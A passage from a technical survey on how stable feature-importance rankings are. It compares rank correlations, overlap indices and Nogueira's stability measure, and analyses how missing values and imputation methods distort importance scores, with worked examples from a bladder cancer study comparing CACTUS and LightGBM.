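Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The parameter $q$, called the "persistence", lies between 0 and 1. The literature writes it as $p$, but here $p$ is the number of features. If a reader starts at the top of a list, $q$ is the probability of going on to the next item each time. The reader gets through 5 items on average if $q$ is 0.8, and 10 if it is 0.9.

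For lists that stop at depth $k$, the usual estimate assumes that the agreement at depth $k$ continues for ever:

$$\mathrm{RBO}_{\mathrm{ext}} = A_k\,q^k + (1 - q)\sum_{h=1}^{k} q^{\,h-1} A_h$$

Webber and colleagues also derived lower and upper bounds by assuming that the unseen parts of the lists agree as little or as much as possible. Corsi and Urbano extended the estimate and the bounds to lists with ties. An analyst can place tied items at the same rank, average over all ways of breaking the ties, or correct for the lost information as in tau-b. In Corsi and Urbano's tests on search results with ties, handling ties explicitly instead of simply breaking them changed the score by more than 0.01 in about 12% of comparisons.

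Two invented changes to a ranking of 89 features illustrate how the measures respond. In the first, the top ten stay in place and the other 79 are randomly reordered. In the second, the top ten reverse their order and the other 79 stay in place.

| Measure | Top ten kept, rest shuffled (average) | Top ten reversed, rest kept |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.30 | 0.997 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.21 | 0.98 |
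| Weighted tau, weights $1/r$ | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $q = 0.9$ | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Top-10 overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A clinician who reads only the top ten features would not notice the first disturbance but would probably be alarmed by the second, the reversal. Rho and tau both score the first as worse. Weighted tau does too, but by a smaller margin, and only rank-biased overlap scores the reversal as worse.

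Vigna objects to rank-biased overlap because its weights fall exponentially. Such weights are reasonable for short lists, or when only the first few items matter, but on a long list nearly everything below the top has almost no effect on the score. Rank-biased overlap is also not a correlation, so a reversed list does not score −1.

It is also hard to know what counts as a low score. Dragnev, in *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings*, points out that rank-biased overlap has no reference value for unrelated rankings, but one is easy to derive for complete rankings of the same $p$ features. Two random rankings share an average of $h^2/p$ features in their top $h$, so the expected agreement at depth $h$ is $h/p$, and the weighted sum over all depths is about $1/\big(p(1-q)\big)$. With 89 features, this is 0.11 for $q = 0.9$ and 0.06 for $q = 0.8$.

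### Top-k overlap and chance

Top-$k$ overlap is simpler than rank correlation. If two lists of the $k$ leading features share $r$ features, their overlap is $r/k$. The Jaccard index divides $r$ by the number of distinct features in the two lists combined, which is $2k - r$. It is lower than $r/k$ unless the lists are identical or share no features. When $k$ is fixed, a higher overlap always means a higher Jaccard index, so the choice between them cannot change which of two models looks more stable.

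Both values depend on how many features there were to choose from. Two random selections of ten features from 89 share $10 \times 10/89 = 1.12$ on average. If there were only 15 features to choose from, they would share 6.7, and an overlap of 67% would mean nothing. Kuncheva's index, published in 2007, corrects for this by subtracting the expected overlap from both the actual overlap and the maximum:

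$$\mathrm{KI} = \frac{r - k^2/p}{k - k^2/p}$$

Random selection now scores 0 on average and identical lists still score 1.

The correction is small when $k$ is a tiny fraction of $p$. Łukaszuk and Krawczuk (2024), in *Importance of feature selection stability in the classifier evaluation*, call it minimal for their seven gene datasets, which have far more features than the models select. They trained four kinds of classifier on training sets that differed by a controlled number of patients. In all 28 combinations of dataset and classifier, overlap fell as more patients were replaced, while accuracy hardly changed. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its leading features will stay the same when the training data change.

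Kuncheva's index requires lists of equal length. That is no problem for a top ten, but it rules out lists such as "all features with a score above zero", whose length can change with every retraining. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, set out five properties that a stability measure should have:

- It is defined for any collection of lists, including lists of different lengths.
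- It falls whenever the selection of features becomes more variable.
- Its upper and lower limits do not depend on the number of features or the length of the lists.
- It reaches its maximum if all the lists are identical, and only then. One earlier measure stays at 1 even when half of the lists leave out a feature that the other half include.
- Its average under random selection is constant, and for convenience zero.

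They checked 15 published measures, and none had all five properties. The Jaccard index and plain overlap lack only the correction for chance, and Kuncheva's index lacks only the first property. Their own measure has all of them. For $m$ lists with an average length of $\bar{k}$, where $\pi_i$ is the share of lists that include feature $i$,

$$\hat{\Phi} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_i \frac{m}{m-1}\,\pi_i(1 - \pi_i)}{\frac{\bar{k}}{p}\left(1 - \frac{\bar{k}}{p}\right)}$$

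A feature in every list or in none adds nothing to the numerator, and a feature in half of the lists adds the most. The denominator is the numerator's expected value under random selection. When all lists have the same length, $\hat{\Phi}$ equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs of lists.

The measure also comes with a confidence interval, which is rare in this field. To calculate it for lists of equal length $k$, add up the values of $\pi_i$ for the features in list $j$ and call the total $t_j$. This total is high if the list is typical of the collection. The estimated variance of $\hat{\Phi}$ then simplifies to

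$$v = \frac{4}{m^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{t_j - \bar{t}}{k - k^2/p}\right)^2$$

and the 95% interval is $\hat{\Phi} \pm 1.96\sqrt{v}$. To compare two methods, divide the difference between their values of $\hat{\Phi}$ by $\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}$. A result beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The interval assumes that the lists are independent results of the same procedure. Lists from 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% deletion do not meet this assumption, because each level is a different procedure. Repeating the random deletion many times at one missingness level would meet it, but $\hat{\Phi}$ would then measure how well those lists agree with each other, and they could all agree on a top ten quite different from the baseline. The interval also requires more than two lists, because the totals $t_1$ and $t_2$ for two lists are always equal, which gives an interval of zero width however little the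 lists overlap.

The test for comparing methods also treats the two estimates as independent, whereas a deletion test normally trains both models on the same damaged tables. If an unlucky deletion hurts both models at once, the test overstates the uncertainty of the difference between them and may miss a real one.

### Weighting the overlap by importance

Overlap gives equal weight to a model's main predictor and a feature it barely uses. Hamer and Dupont (2021) show in *An Importance Weighted Feature Selection Stability Measure* that this can be misleading. In one case from their experiments, a method selected 20 features in each run and the overlap measure $\hat{\Phi}$ was 0.72, which suggests good stability. But the 15 features it selected most often accounted for only about a quarter of the total importance, and the features that contributed most to the predictions changed from run to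 run. In another example, the same features appeared in every run, so $\hat{\Phi}$ was at its maximum of 1, although their importance varied widely.

A developer who tunes a model for both accuracy and stability can end up with one that always selects the same weak features, which raises the overlap without making the explanation more reliable.

Their measure replaces the count of shared features with the importance that the two runs have in common. First scale the scores in each list so that they add up to $k$. For two lists, with $I_{i1}$ and $I_{i2}$ as the scaled scores of feature $i$ (zero if the list leaves it out), the measure is

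$$\phi_{iw} = \frac{\sum_i \min(I_{i1}, I_{i2}) - c}{k - c}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\min(I_{i1}, I_{j2})$$

A feature with 30% of the importance in one run and 10% in the other contributes the 10% that both runs share. The term $c$ corrects for chance. If all selected features are equally important, the formula reduces to Kuncheva's index. In the two examples above, it gives 0.21 and 0.53.

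Correlated features remain a problem. Hamer and Dupont simulated five groups of correlated features and varied their size. When the method selected whole groups, $\hat{\Phi}$ rose as the groups grew, because each consistently selected group was counted many times, while the weighted measure stayed about constant. When the method picked one or a few arbitrary members of each group, both measures fell. Replacing one biomarker with a near-duplicate thus lowers both measures, even though the model has hardly changed. A measure by Sechidis and colleagues treats such features as interchangeable and worked well in that case, but in one of the other simulations it fell without limit as the groups grew.

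### Nine features against six

The bladder cancer tables of Andrys-Ölek and colleagues allow a direct comparison of these measures. After 30% deletion, CACTUS's top ten has lost microalbumin and gained VEGF, a growth factor, so nine of its ten features remain. LightGBM's has lost four features (recurrent urinary infections, EGF in the urine, clusterin and D-dimer), so six remain. With 89 features, Kuncheva's index is

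$$\frac{9 - 1.12}{10 - 1.12} = 0.89 \quad\text{for CACTUS and}\quad \frac{6 - 1.12}{10 - 1.12} = 0.55 \quad\text{for LightGBM.}$$

Nogueira and colleagues use a rule of thumb from research on agreement between raters, under which values above 0.75 are excellent and values below 0.40 are poor. By that standard, CACTUS's value is excellent and LightGBM's falls between the two thresholds.

To compute a rank correlation from the published lists, the simplest method is to keep the shared features and renumber them. CACTUS's nine shared features have squared rank differences that add up to 78, and LightGBM's six have a total of 22:

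$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 78}{9 \times 80} = 0.35 \quad\text{and}\quad \rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 22}{6 \times 35} = 0.37$$

| Measure | CACTUS | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10 overlap | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Jaccard index | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Kuncheva's index | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Importance-weighted measure | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Spearman's rho, shared features | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Kendall's tau, shared features | 0.28 | 0.33 |
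| Rank-biased overlap, $q = 0.9$ | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $q = 0.8$ | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $q = 0.7$ | 0.42 | 0.44 |

CACTUS is far ahead on membership, the models are about level on order, and the winner on rank-biased overlap depends on $q$.

CACTUS's low rho comes largely from its nearly equal scores. Cystatin-B alone accounts for 49 of the 78 in the sum of squares, because it rose from last to second among the nine shared features, although its score hardly changed. Without it, rho would be 0.76. (Averaging the ranks of features that are tied to three decimals hardly matters, and gives 0.37 instead of 0.35.)

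LightGBM's scores are much further apart than CACTUS's, and its order changed because some of them moved a long way. NSE lost 61% of its score, and the blood protein complex PAI-1/tPA gained 71%. These two features account for 18 of the 22 in LightGBM's sum of squared rank differences. The two values of rho are nearly equal, but LightGBM's reshuffle is more concerning than CACTUS's. Neither value means much with so few features, since random orders would give rho a standard deviation of 0.35 with nine features and 0.45 with six.

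The calculation also leaves out every feature that dropped off a list, which favours LightGBM because it lost four. There are other ways to treat the absent features, and the choice decides which model wins:

| Treatment of features outside a top ten | Rho, CACTUS | Rho, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Include those in the other top ten, tied for last place | 0.16 | 0.53 |
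| Include all 89 features, with those outside the top ten tied for last place | 0.88 | 0.60 |

In the second row, LightGBM benefits because the features it lost were already near the bottom of its list. In the third, rho depends so much more on which features stay in the top ten than on their order that it is close to Kuncheva's index. A rank correlation between two top-ten lists therefore can't be interpreted unless we know how the study handled features missing from one of the lists. Using the full ranking of all 89 features would avoid this problem, but noise among the lowest-ranked features would then strongly affect the correlation.

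The advantage in membership is fragile too, because it depends on cutting the lists at ten. Here is the number of shared features for every shorter cut-off:

| Length of list, $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| LightGBM | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

LightGBM matches or beats CACTUS at every list length up to eight. The four features that dropped out of LightGBM's list were the bottom four at baseline, with scores between 92 and 76, where its scores are nearly as flat as those of CACTUS. For a panel of ten markers, CACTUS did clearly better in this comparison, with one marker replaced compared with four for LightGBM. For a panel of six, one marker would have been replaced using LightGBM and two using CACTUS.

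This pattern also explains the results for rank-biased overlap. A low $q$ puts most of the weight on the first few places, where LightGBM does slightly better, while a high $q$ gives more weight to the ninth and tenth places, where CACTUS does better. Even at $q = 0.9$ the evidence is weak, because the score could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.70 for CACTUS and from 0.49 to 0.70 for LightGBM, depending on the unpublished parts of the rankings.

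Weighting by importance barely changes the result for LightGBM. The four lost features held only 22% of the importance in its top ten, which raises the weighted measure, but NSE's share fell from 26% to 11%, which lowers it. The weights also make little difference for CACTUS, because its features have almost equal scores.

CACTUS also kept more features than LightGBM at the other missingness levels, with nine against six after 10% deletion and eight against seven after 20%. Over all four lists, $\hat{\Phi}$ is 0.79 for CACTUS and 0.57 for LightGBM. These figures describe one set of deletions and have no valid confidence interval.

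### Choosing a measure

With so many measures available, an analyst can usually find one that favours a particular model. Nogueira and colleagues cite Boulesteix and Slawski's warning that researchers may end up choosing whichever measure makes their own method look most stable. The best protection is to choose the measure, and the value of $k$ or $q$, before running the experiment, based on how people will use the ranking.

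| Measure | Question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | Did features keep their places across the whole list? | Whether a change was at the top or the bottom, and how close the scores were |
| Kendall's tau | How many pairs of features kept their order? | The same as for rho |
| Weighted tau | Did pairs keep their order, especially near the top? | How close the scores were; the result depends on the weights |
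| Rank-biased overlap | Would someone reading down from the top find the same features? | Almost everything far down the list; the result depends on $q$ |
| Top-k overlap, Jaccard index | How many of the leading features remain? | Order within the list, near misses at the cut-off, and overlap by chance |
| Kuncheva's index | How many remain, beyond what chance would produce? | Order and near misses; it needs lists of equal length |
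| Measure of Nogueira and colleagues | How consistent is the selection over many runs? | Order, importance, and whether the runs agree with the baseline (unless it is one of the lists) |
| Importance-weighted measure | How much of the model's importance stays with the same features? | A general fall in all scores, and swaps between near-duplicate features |

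## Why importance scores shift when values go missing

A missing value can change an importance score in two ways. If the value is missing from the training table, the fitted model changes. Even when the model stays the same, a value missing from the records that the analyst scores changes the attributions. Either way, the result depends heavily on what the analyst puts in the gap.

However the analyst handles missing values, having fewer values per column makes every estimate noisier. Losing 30% of a column, for example, raises the standard error of a slope by about 20%. Unlike the other effects of missing data, this noise pushes slopes up as often as down, so it can reorder features with similar scores without favouring any of them. Scores based on absolute values are a partial exception, because noise raises them when the true score is near zero.

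### Mean filling in a linear model

Vo and colleagues worked out what mean filling does in the simplest case, a linear regression on one feature with values missing completely at random. A record's Shapley value is again the slope times its distance from the training average, so a gap filled with the average gets zero. If $O$ is the set of records with an observed value, $z_j$ is the value in record $j$, and $\beta'$ and $\bar{x}'$ are the slope and average after filling, the mean absolute Shapley value over $m$ records becomes

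$$s' = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in O} \big|\beta'(z_j - \bar{x}')\big|$$

The sum omits the records with gaps, but the denominator still includes them. If a share $d$ of the records have gaps and the slope stays the same, the importance falls on average to $(1-d)$ times its original size.

In the example with four patients, age ranked first with a mean size of 0.20, ahead of smoking with 0.15. Suppose the hospital loses patient A's age and fills in the average, 65. Patient A's score for age changes from −0.30 to zero, the mean size for age drops to 0.125, and smoking ranks first. If the hospital loses patient B's age instead, the mean size drops only to 0.175, and age stays first. Across the four possible cases in which one patient's age is lost, the mean size averages 0.15, or 75% of the original.

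If every column loses the same share of its values, all the scores shrink by the same factor and their order stays the same on average. The mean relative importance change still rises, to 0.24 over the four missingness levels of the bladder cancer study.

Real tables have uneven gaps. In a linear model with mean filling, the bladder cancer biomarker with the most values missing at the start (24%) would keep 76% of its importance and one with the fewest (3%) would keep 97%, so the first would need to matter about 28% more to rank level with the second. (Andrys-Ölek and colleagues used mean filling only for AdaBoost, a boosting method that cannot accept gaps.)

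With one feature, gaps in the training data can raise importance in a particular sample, but they don't tend to. Vo and colleagues also argue that such gaps can raise importance because mean filling shrinks the column's variance, and the slope is the covariance with the outcome divided by that variance. But a filled gap adds nothing to the covariance either, so both shrink by the same factor on average. The slope after mean filling is exactly the slope fitted to only the rows with observed values. In this simple case, the systematic drop in importance comes entirely from scoring records with gaps, and scoring intact records avoids it.

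### Other ways to fill a gap

The same arithmetic gives different results for other ways of filling in the missing values. The table shows results for one feature that is normally distributed, is linearly related to the outcome, and has 30% of its values missing completely at random. All sizes are relative to those with complete data.

| Filling | Slope | Importance, filled records | Importance, intact records |
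|---|---|---|---|
| Column mean | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Random draw from the observed values | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Zero, in an age column with mean 65 and standard deviation 10 | 7% | 25% | 18% |
| Best linear guess from the outcome, if the two have a squared correlation of 0.5 | 118% | 107% | 118% |

Random draws keep the column's spread, but the drawn values are unrelated to the patients they are assigned to. This weakens the column's correlation with the outcome and therefore reduces its slope.

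Zero filling creates an artificial cluster, here a large group of patients aged zero. The distance between this cluster and the recorded ages accounts for 93% of the column's variance after filling and flattens the regression line. A tree is less affected, because a single split at, say, age 10 separates the cluster from the recorded ages. If two columns have gaps in the same rows, as when a laboratory loses a rack of samples, the shared zeros make the columns strongly correlated. Standardising the columns to a mean of zero before filling prevents all of this, because zero filling is then the same as mean filling.

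By contrast, guessing a feature's missing values from the outcome makes the relation between the two look stronger than it is, because the guesses lie exactly on a line, without the scatter of real data.

*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* found that filling in missing values can make features look either less or more important than they are. The study simulated tables of 1,000 records with 10%, 20% or 40% missing, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. In a simulation with a linear outcome, filling gaps with the mean made features look less important than they were, by both permutation importance and mean absolute Shapley values, and the error grew as more data went missing. MissForest, which predicts each gap with random forests, made them look more important. The study suggests this is because MissForest had the outcome among its predictors. MICE, which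 also used the outcome but adds realistic random variation to its guesses, gave scores close to the true ones.

The study then deleted 40% of the values in a table of 1,599 red wines used to predict quality. Mean filling roughly preserved the order of the features but greatly reduced the importance of alcohol, the top-ranked feature. The squared prediction error was 0.41 with complete data, 0.48 with mean filling and 0.42 with MICE.

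### Credit passes to correlated features

With more than one feature, gaps in the training data do change the slopes systematically. Suppose the outcome depends only on feature 1, with a slope of 1, and feature 2 has a correlation of $r$ with feature 1 but no effect of its own. On complete data, the regression gives slopes of 1 and 0. If feature 1 then loses a share $d$ of its values and the analyst fills in the mean, the expected slopes are

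$$b_1 = \frac{1 - r^2}{1 - (1-d)\,r^2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{d\,r}{1 - (1-d)\,r^2}$$

When a value of feature 1 is missing, feature 2 still contains some information about it, so the regression starts to use feature 2. A linear model has only one slope per feature, so feature 2's new slope applies in every row, including those where feature 1 is present.

The table below lists importance scores for $r = 0.8$ when the analyst scores filled records, as a share of feature 1's importance in complete data. In the last two columns, both features lose the same share of values independently.

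| Share deleted | Feature 1, gaps only in feature 1 | Feature 2, gaps only in feature 1 | Feature 1, gaps in both | Feature 2, gaps in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

When only feature 1 has missing values, the feature with no effect overtakes it in importance at about 31% missing. When both features lose the same share of values, this never happens. The usual deletion test removes the same share from every column, so it may make a ranking look more stable than it would be in a hospital where one test is missing far more often than another.

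A filling method that uses the relation between the columns can prevent the transfer. If the analyst fills each gap in feature 1 with the best prediction from feature 2, the slopes stay at 1 and 0. With 30% of values missing, feature 1 then keeps 94% of its importance. This is the main argument for methods such as MICE, although they have to estimate that relation from the incomplete data.

### When the model accepts gaps

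Tree models that accept missing values don't need them filled in, but they still have to send incomplete records down some branch. Suppose half the patients have a high protein level and a 30% risk of cancer, the other half have a low level and a 10% risk, and 40% of the protein values are missing completely at random. The patients with missing values have an average risk of 20%. If XGBoost sends them down the same branch as the high-protein patients, the combined group has a risk of about 24%. The split then gives protein a Shapley value of about +4 percentage points for every patient whose protein level is unknown. A linear model with missing values replaced by the mean would give protein a Shapley value of zero for these patients. Later splits can correct the tree model's prediction, but only by using protein again.

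Missing values can also carry information. If doctors order the urine test mainly when they suspect cancer, a tree can learn from whether a result exists. Protein's importance score then reflects both the protein level and the doctor's decision to test. Filling the gaps with a constant doesn't necessarily remove this signal, because a tree can isolate that constant with one or two splits.

Vo and colleagues found such lopsided attributions in the California housing data, although they had deleted the values completely at random. With XGBoost and 40% missing, some missing incomes had Shapley values as high as about 1.6, while missing latitudes and longitudes had values as low as −1.2. The importance of median income rose from 0.33 at 20% missing to 0.69 at 80%, but with the study's six imputation methods it fell slightly, from about 0.15 to 0.13. A default branch explains why the Shapley values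 of missing entries lie on one side of zero, but it doesn't obviously explain why the importance rose, when in the protein example it falls from 10 points to 6.

The California comparison is also flawed because the baseline and the imputed versions used linear regression, so the difference for XGBoost combines a change of model with a change in how missing values were handled. The study's two classification tasks, recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) and identifying types of glass from 214 samples, are a fairer test because they used XGBoost throughout. The table gives the mean squared error of the Shapley values relative to those from a model trained on complete data. DIMV predicts missing values from the other columns under a Gaussian model.

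| Dataset and share missing | XGBoost with gaps | Mean filling | MICE | DIMV | MissForest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 20% | 0.038 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| MNIST, 80% | 0.142 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| Glass, 20% | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Glass, 40% | 0.186 | 0.080 | 0.063 | 0.057 | 0.071 |
| Glass, 60% | 0.149 | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.050 | 0.060 |

Letting XGBoost handle the missing values itself distorted the Shapley values more than even mean filling did, in every row. This is good evidence about the size of the attributions but little evidence about rankings.

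A more reassuring result for rankings comes from *ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia risk score based on UK Biobank, a large British health study. The developers trained a CatBoost model, another kind of boosted trees, on 38 features twice, first filling gaps with random draws and then letting CatBoost handle the gaps itself. The same six features ranked highest both times, including age, a genetic risk score and the number of medications. Most changes were in the middle of the list, where features moved only a few places. The largest change was for length of mobile phone use, which fell from 25th to 34th.

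The two studies are compatible because two treatments can agree with each other while both are wrong. Vo and colleagues could check for this by comparing each treatment with complete data, but the dementia study could not because its gaps were real. Even so, the leading features in the California data also stayed the same under every treatment.

### Accurate predictions, distorted importance

Neither the accuracy of a model's predictions nor the accuracy of the filled values reliably shows how accurate the importance scores will be, though analysts often choose an imputation method by one or the other. In the California data at 60% missing, MissForest led to a lower prediction error than DIMV (0.243 against 0.270) but a higher Shapley error (0.097 against 0.076). These regression results need some caution because the Shapley error for mean filling was, oddly, lower at 80% missing than at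 20%. The glass data offer a clearer example. At 40% missing, MICE had a lower Shapley error than mean filling, even though its filled values were by far the least accurate of the six methods (a squared error of 1.617, against 0.782 for mean filling).

Shadbahr, Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Classification of datasets with imputed missing values* that judging each filled value by its distance from the true one favors guesses near the middle of the column, even when the filled column looks nothing like real data. In their simulated dataset, MICE did worst on this measure and mean filling was among the best, but MICE was best and mean filling worst when they compared the overall distribution of the data before and after filling. Importance depends on the spread of the columns and the relations between them, so the match between distributions should matter more than the distance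 between individual values.

They also tested how imputation quality affects explanations. They simulated a dataset of 1,000 records and 25 equally important features, designed so that each feature's Shapley values should be symmetric, and deleted 25% or 50% of the values completely at random. For each of three types of classifier, they picked two models that predicted well, one trained on well-imputed data and one on poorly imputed data, and compared how lopsided their Shapley values were.

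| Classifier | Well-imputed data | Poorly imputed data | Features with less lopsided values under good imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | MICE | Mean filling | 21 of 25 |
| NGBoost | MICE | GAIN | 19 of 25 |
| XGBoost | MICE | GAIN | 15 of 25 |

Shadbahr and colleagues conclude that models trained on poorly imputed data can give features spurious importance. Their random forest result supports this well. Their XGBoost result doesn't, because 25 coin tosses would give 15 or more heads about one time in five. Lopsidedness is also an indirect measure. All 25 features were equally important by design, so the study could have tested the conclusion directly by measuring how unequal their scores became.

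Baysal Erez, Flokstra and colleagues compared seven imputation methods in *The Impact of Missing Data Imputation on Model Performance and Explainability* (BNAIC 2024). They used three datasets: Iris (150 flowers, 4 features), Appendicitis (106 patients, 7 features) and a lung dataset (73 records, 325 features). They deleted 10%, 50% or 70% of the training values, either completely at random or not at random, and trained random forests. The test records stayed intact, so any change in the Shapley values came from the retrained model.

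The error in Shapley values grew in nearly every case as more values went missing. Mean filling changed the explanations most when values were missing not at random. The best method depended on the goal.

| Method | Error of the filled values | Accuracy of the random forest |
|---|---|---|
| SoftImpute | 2.22 (lowest) | 0.82 (lowest) |
| Neural network (MLP) | 2.72 (highest) | 0.90 (highest) |

Predictions were thus worst with the most accurately filled values and best with the least accurate ones. Much of this difference could be luck, given five repetitions and test sets of about 20 to 30 records, but the result doesn't support choosing a method by the error of its filled values. Baysal Erez and colleagues also observed lower Shapley errors in the lung dataset. This is partly because the Shapley values of a prediction have a fixed total, and each feature's share is much smaller when that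 total is split among 325 features rather than four.

More recent work confirms that imputation can bias Shapley values even when the model never changes. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, studied data from several hospitals or sensor stations, where some sites never record certain features. They kept a trained model fixed and estimated its global Shapley values from the combined data. When they imputed the missing blocks first, the mean squared error was up to 3.1 times that of methods without imputation. In their clinical data, standard imputation could even do worse than using only the one complete site. The comparison favours their own method, but they give a general reason for the error. Computing a Shapley value means averaging predictions over many combinations of known and unknown features, and imputed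 values distort those averages by different amounts for different combinations.

Dropping incomplete rows avoids artificial values but can leave a very different group of patients. *Mission imputable* (Saha Roy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,337 hospital patients with COVID-19, of whom only 317 had complete laboratory results. Of these, 89% went into intensive care, compared with 32% of all the patients, because doctors test the sickest patients most. A model trained on the complete rows relied heavily on carbon dioxide pressure in the blood and certain inflammation markers. After imputation, a broader set of lung function and immune markers ranked highest. In a Brazilian dataset with 1,591 patients, 362 of them complete, the leading features for diagnosing COVID-19 were consistent with or without imputation. The ranking for predicting whether patients would get worse changed somewhat,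 with more weight on other viral infections.

The shift in the intensive care data comes from both imputation and the inclusion of ten times as many patients, most of them less severely ill.

### Scoring features one at a time

CACTUS avoids several of these problems because it never fills gaps and scores each feature separately. Capała and colleagues give the score of a feature $x$ with $F$ categories in data with $N$ classes as

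$$s_x = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\;\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|P(x_f \mid C_i) - P(x_f \mid C_j)\big|$$

Here $P(x_f \mid C_i)$ is the probability that a member of class $C_i$ falls into category $f$. *CACTUS* (Gherardini, Varma and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for breast tumours. Smoothness was in the upper category for 52% of benign tumours and 86% of malignant ones, which gives a score of 0.34. The largest perimeter measurement scored 0.84.

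The number of categories in a feature limits its score. With two classes, the differences over all categories add up to at most 2, so a feature with $F$ categories can score at most $2/F$. A feature with two categories can reach 1, but smoking status, which has three (never, past and current), can reach only 0.67.

For a measured quantity such as a protein level, the standard version of CACTUS puts the boundary between the two categories where the cumulative distributions of the two classes are furthest apart. With two classes, the score is then the same as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of the difference between two samples. Its behaviour under random deletion is well understood. Deleting values from one column cannot change the score of another, so no credit passes between correlated features. What remains is sampling noise. If $p$ and $q$ are the shares of high values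 in two classes of $n_1$ and $n_2$ patients, and the boundary stays fixed, deleting a share $d$ moves the score by a typical amount of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{1-d}\left(\frac{p(1-p)}{n_1} + \frac{q(1-q)}{n_2}\right)}$$

The bladder cancer data include 201 patients with cancer and 367 without. For shares near one half, the formula gives about 0.015 when 10% of values are deleted and 0.03 when 30% are. These amounts are small compared with the scores, but enough to reorder CACTUS's top ten features, whose scores are nearly equal.

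Deleting values should also raise the scores slightly by adding noise. Because CACTUS looks for the boundary with the largest difference, even a feature unrelated to cancer would score about 0.08 in these data by chance, and about 0.09 after 30% deletion. The published scores fell instead. The table shows the sum of the ten highest scores at each deletion level, as a share of the baseline sum.

| Patients | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | 30% deleted |
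|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97% | 80% | 79% |
| Men | 91% | 80% | 71% |
| Women | 98% | 94% | 74% |

The top ten features are chosen afresh at each level, so the decline cannot come from features that scored high by chance at baseline. The figures for men are very close to 90%, 80% and 70%, the shares of values that remained. This would happen if the software divided the number of patients in each category by all patients in the class, including those with missing values. CACTUS skips missing values when it makes a prediction, but it may still count these patients when it calculates importance. If this explanation is right, a biomarker with more missing values scores lower for that reason alone, and dividing each score by the share of observed values would correct it.

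Because CACTUS scores each feature separately, it cannot detect interactions between them. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two proteins is high, and each protein is high in half of all patients, independently of the other. Each protein is then high in half of the sick patients and half of the healthy ones, so both score zero, although together they predict the disease perfectly. Capała and colleagues acknowledge that missing such relations may reduce the method's accuracy.

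CACTUS scores also don't account for overlap between features. Two copies of the same measurement both get the full score, and the classifier counts their evidence twice. In the bladder cancer study, the baseline top ten includes both haematuria and BTA, a urine test for a tumour marker. Andrys-Ölek and colleagues note that blood in the urine can cause false positives in the BTA test, so the two scores may partly reflect the same blood. LightGBM, which fits each new tree to the errors left by earlier trees, had haematuria in its top ten but not BTA.

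## Published comparisons of models under growing missingness

Two studies, both run by the developers of CACTUS, used deletion tests to compare it with models built from decision trees, one on 15 datasets and the other on the bladder cancer patients. Both conclude that CACTUS keeps its feature importance steadier than the other models do as values go missing.

### Fifteen datasets

Capała and colleagues posted the first version of their study in January 2024 and a revised version in August. The January version, *The Significance of Data Abstraction Methods in Machine Learning Classification Processes* (Capała, Tworek and Sousa, 2024), compared only the predictions of CACTUS and a random forest. The August version added gradient-boosted trees and the analysis of feature importance. A journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* in 2025.

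The comparison included three versions of CACTUS. The standard version uses two categories per feature. The other two use 20, one with intervals of equal width and the other with equal numbers of records in each category. The researchers had chosen these two because they gave the most accurate predictions on the same 15 datasets with no values deleted.

Ten of the datasets come from DIGEN, a synthetic collection designed to bring out differences between classifiers. The results below describe the mean and spread of relative importance change across deletion levels of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%.

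| Datasets | Records | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 351 | 34 | CACTUS had a lower mean and spread |
| Sonar (rock or metal) | 208 | 60 | CACTUS had a lower mean and spread |
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | 569 | 30 | CACTUS had a lower mean and spread |
| Three DIGEN datasets | 1,000 each | 10 | CACTUS had a lower mean and spread |
| Five DIGEN datasets | 1,000 each | 10 | At least one version of CACTUS had a lower mean, but the spread was mostly large |
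| Two DIGEN datasets | 1,000 each | 10 | Every method had a high mean and spread |
| Higgs (simulated particle decays) | 100,000 | 28 | Random forest had a low mean and spread, with some versions of CACTUS close behind |
| Accelerometer (motor vibration) | 102,000 | 4 | Both rivals were steady and CACTUS did badly |

CACTUS clearly won on six datasets, all with 1,000 records or fewer, and lost on the only two large ones. These results are much stronger evidence for an advantage on small tables, which it was built for, than for an advantage on tables in general.

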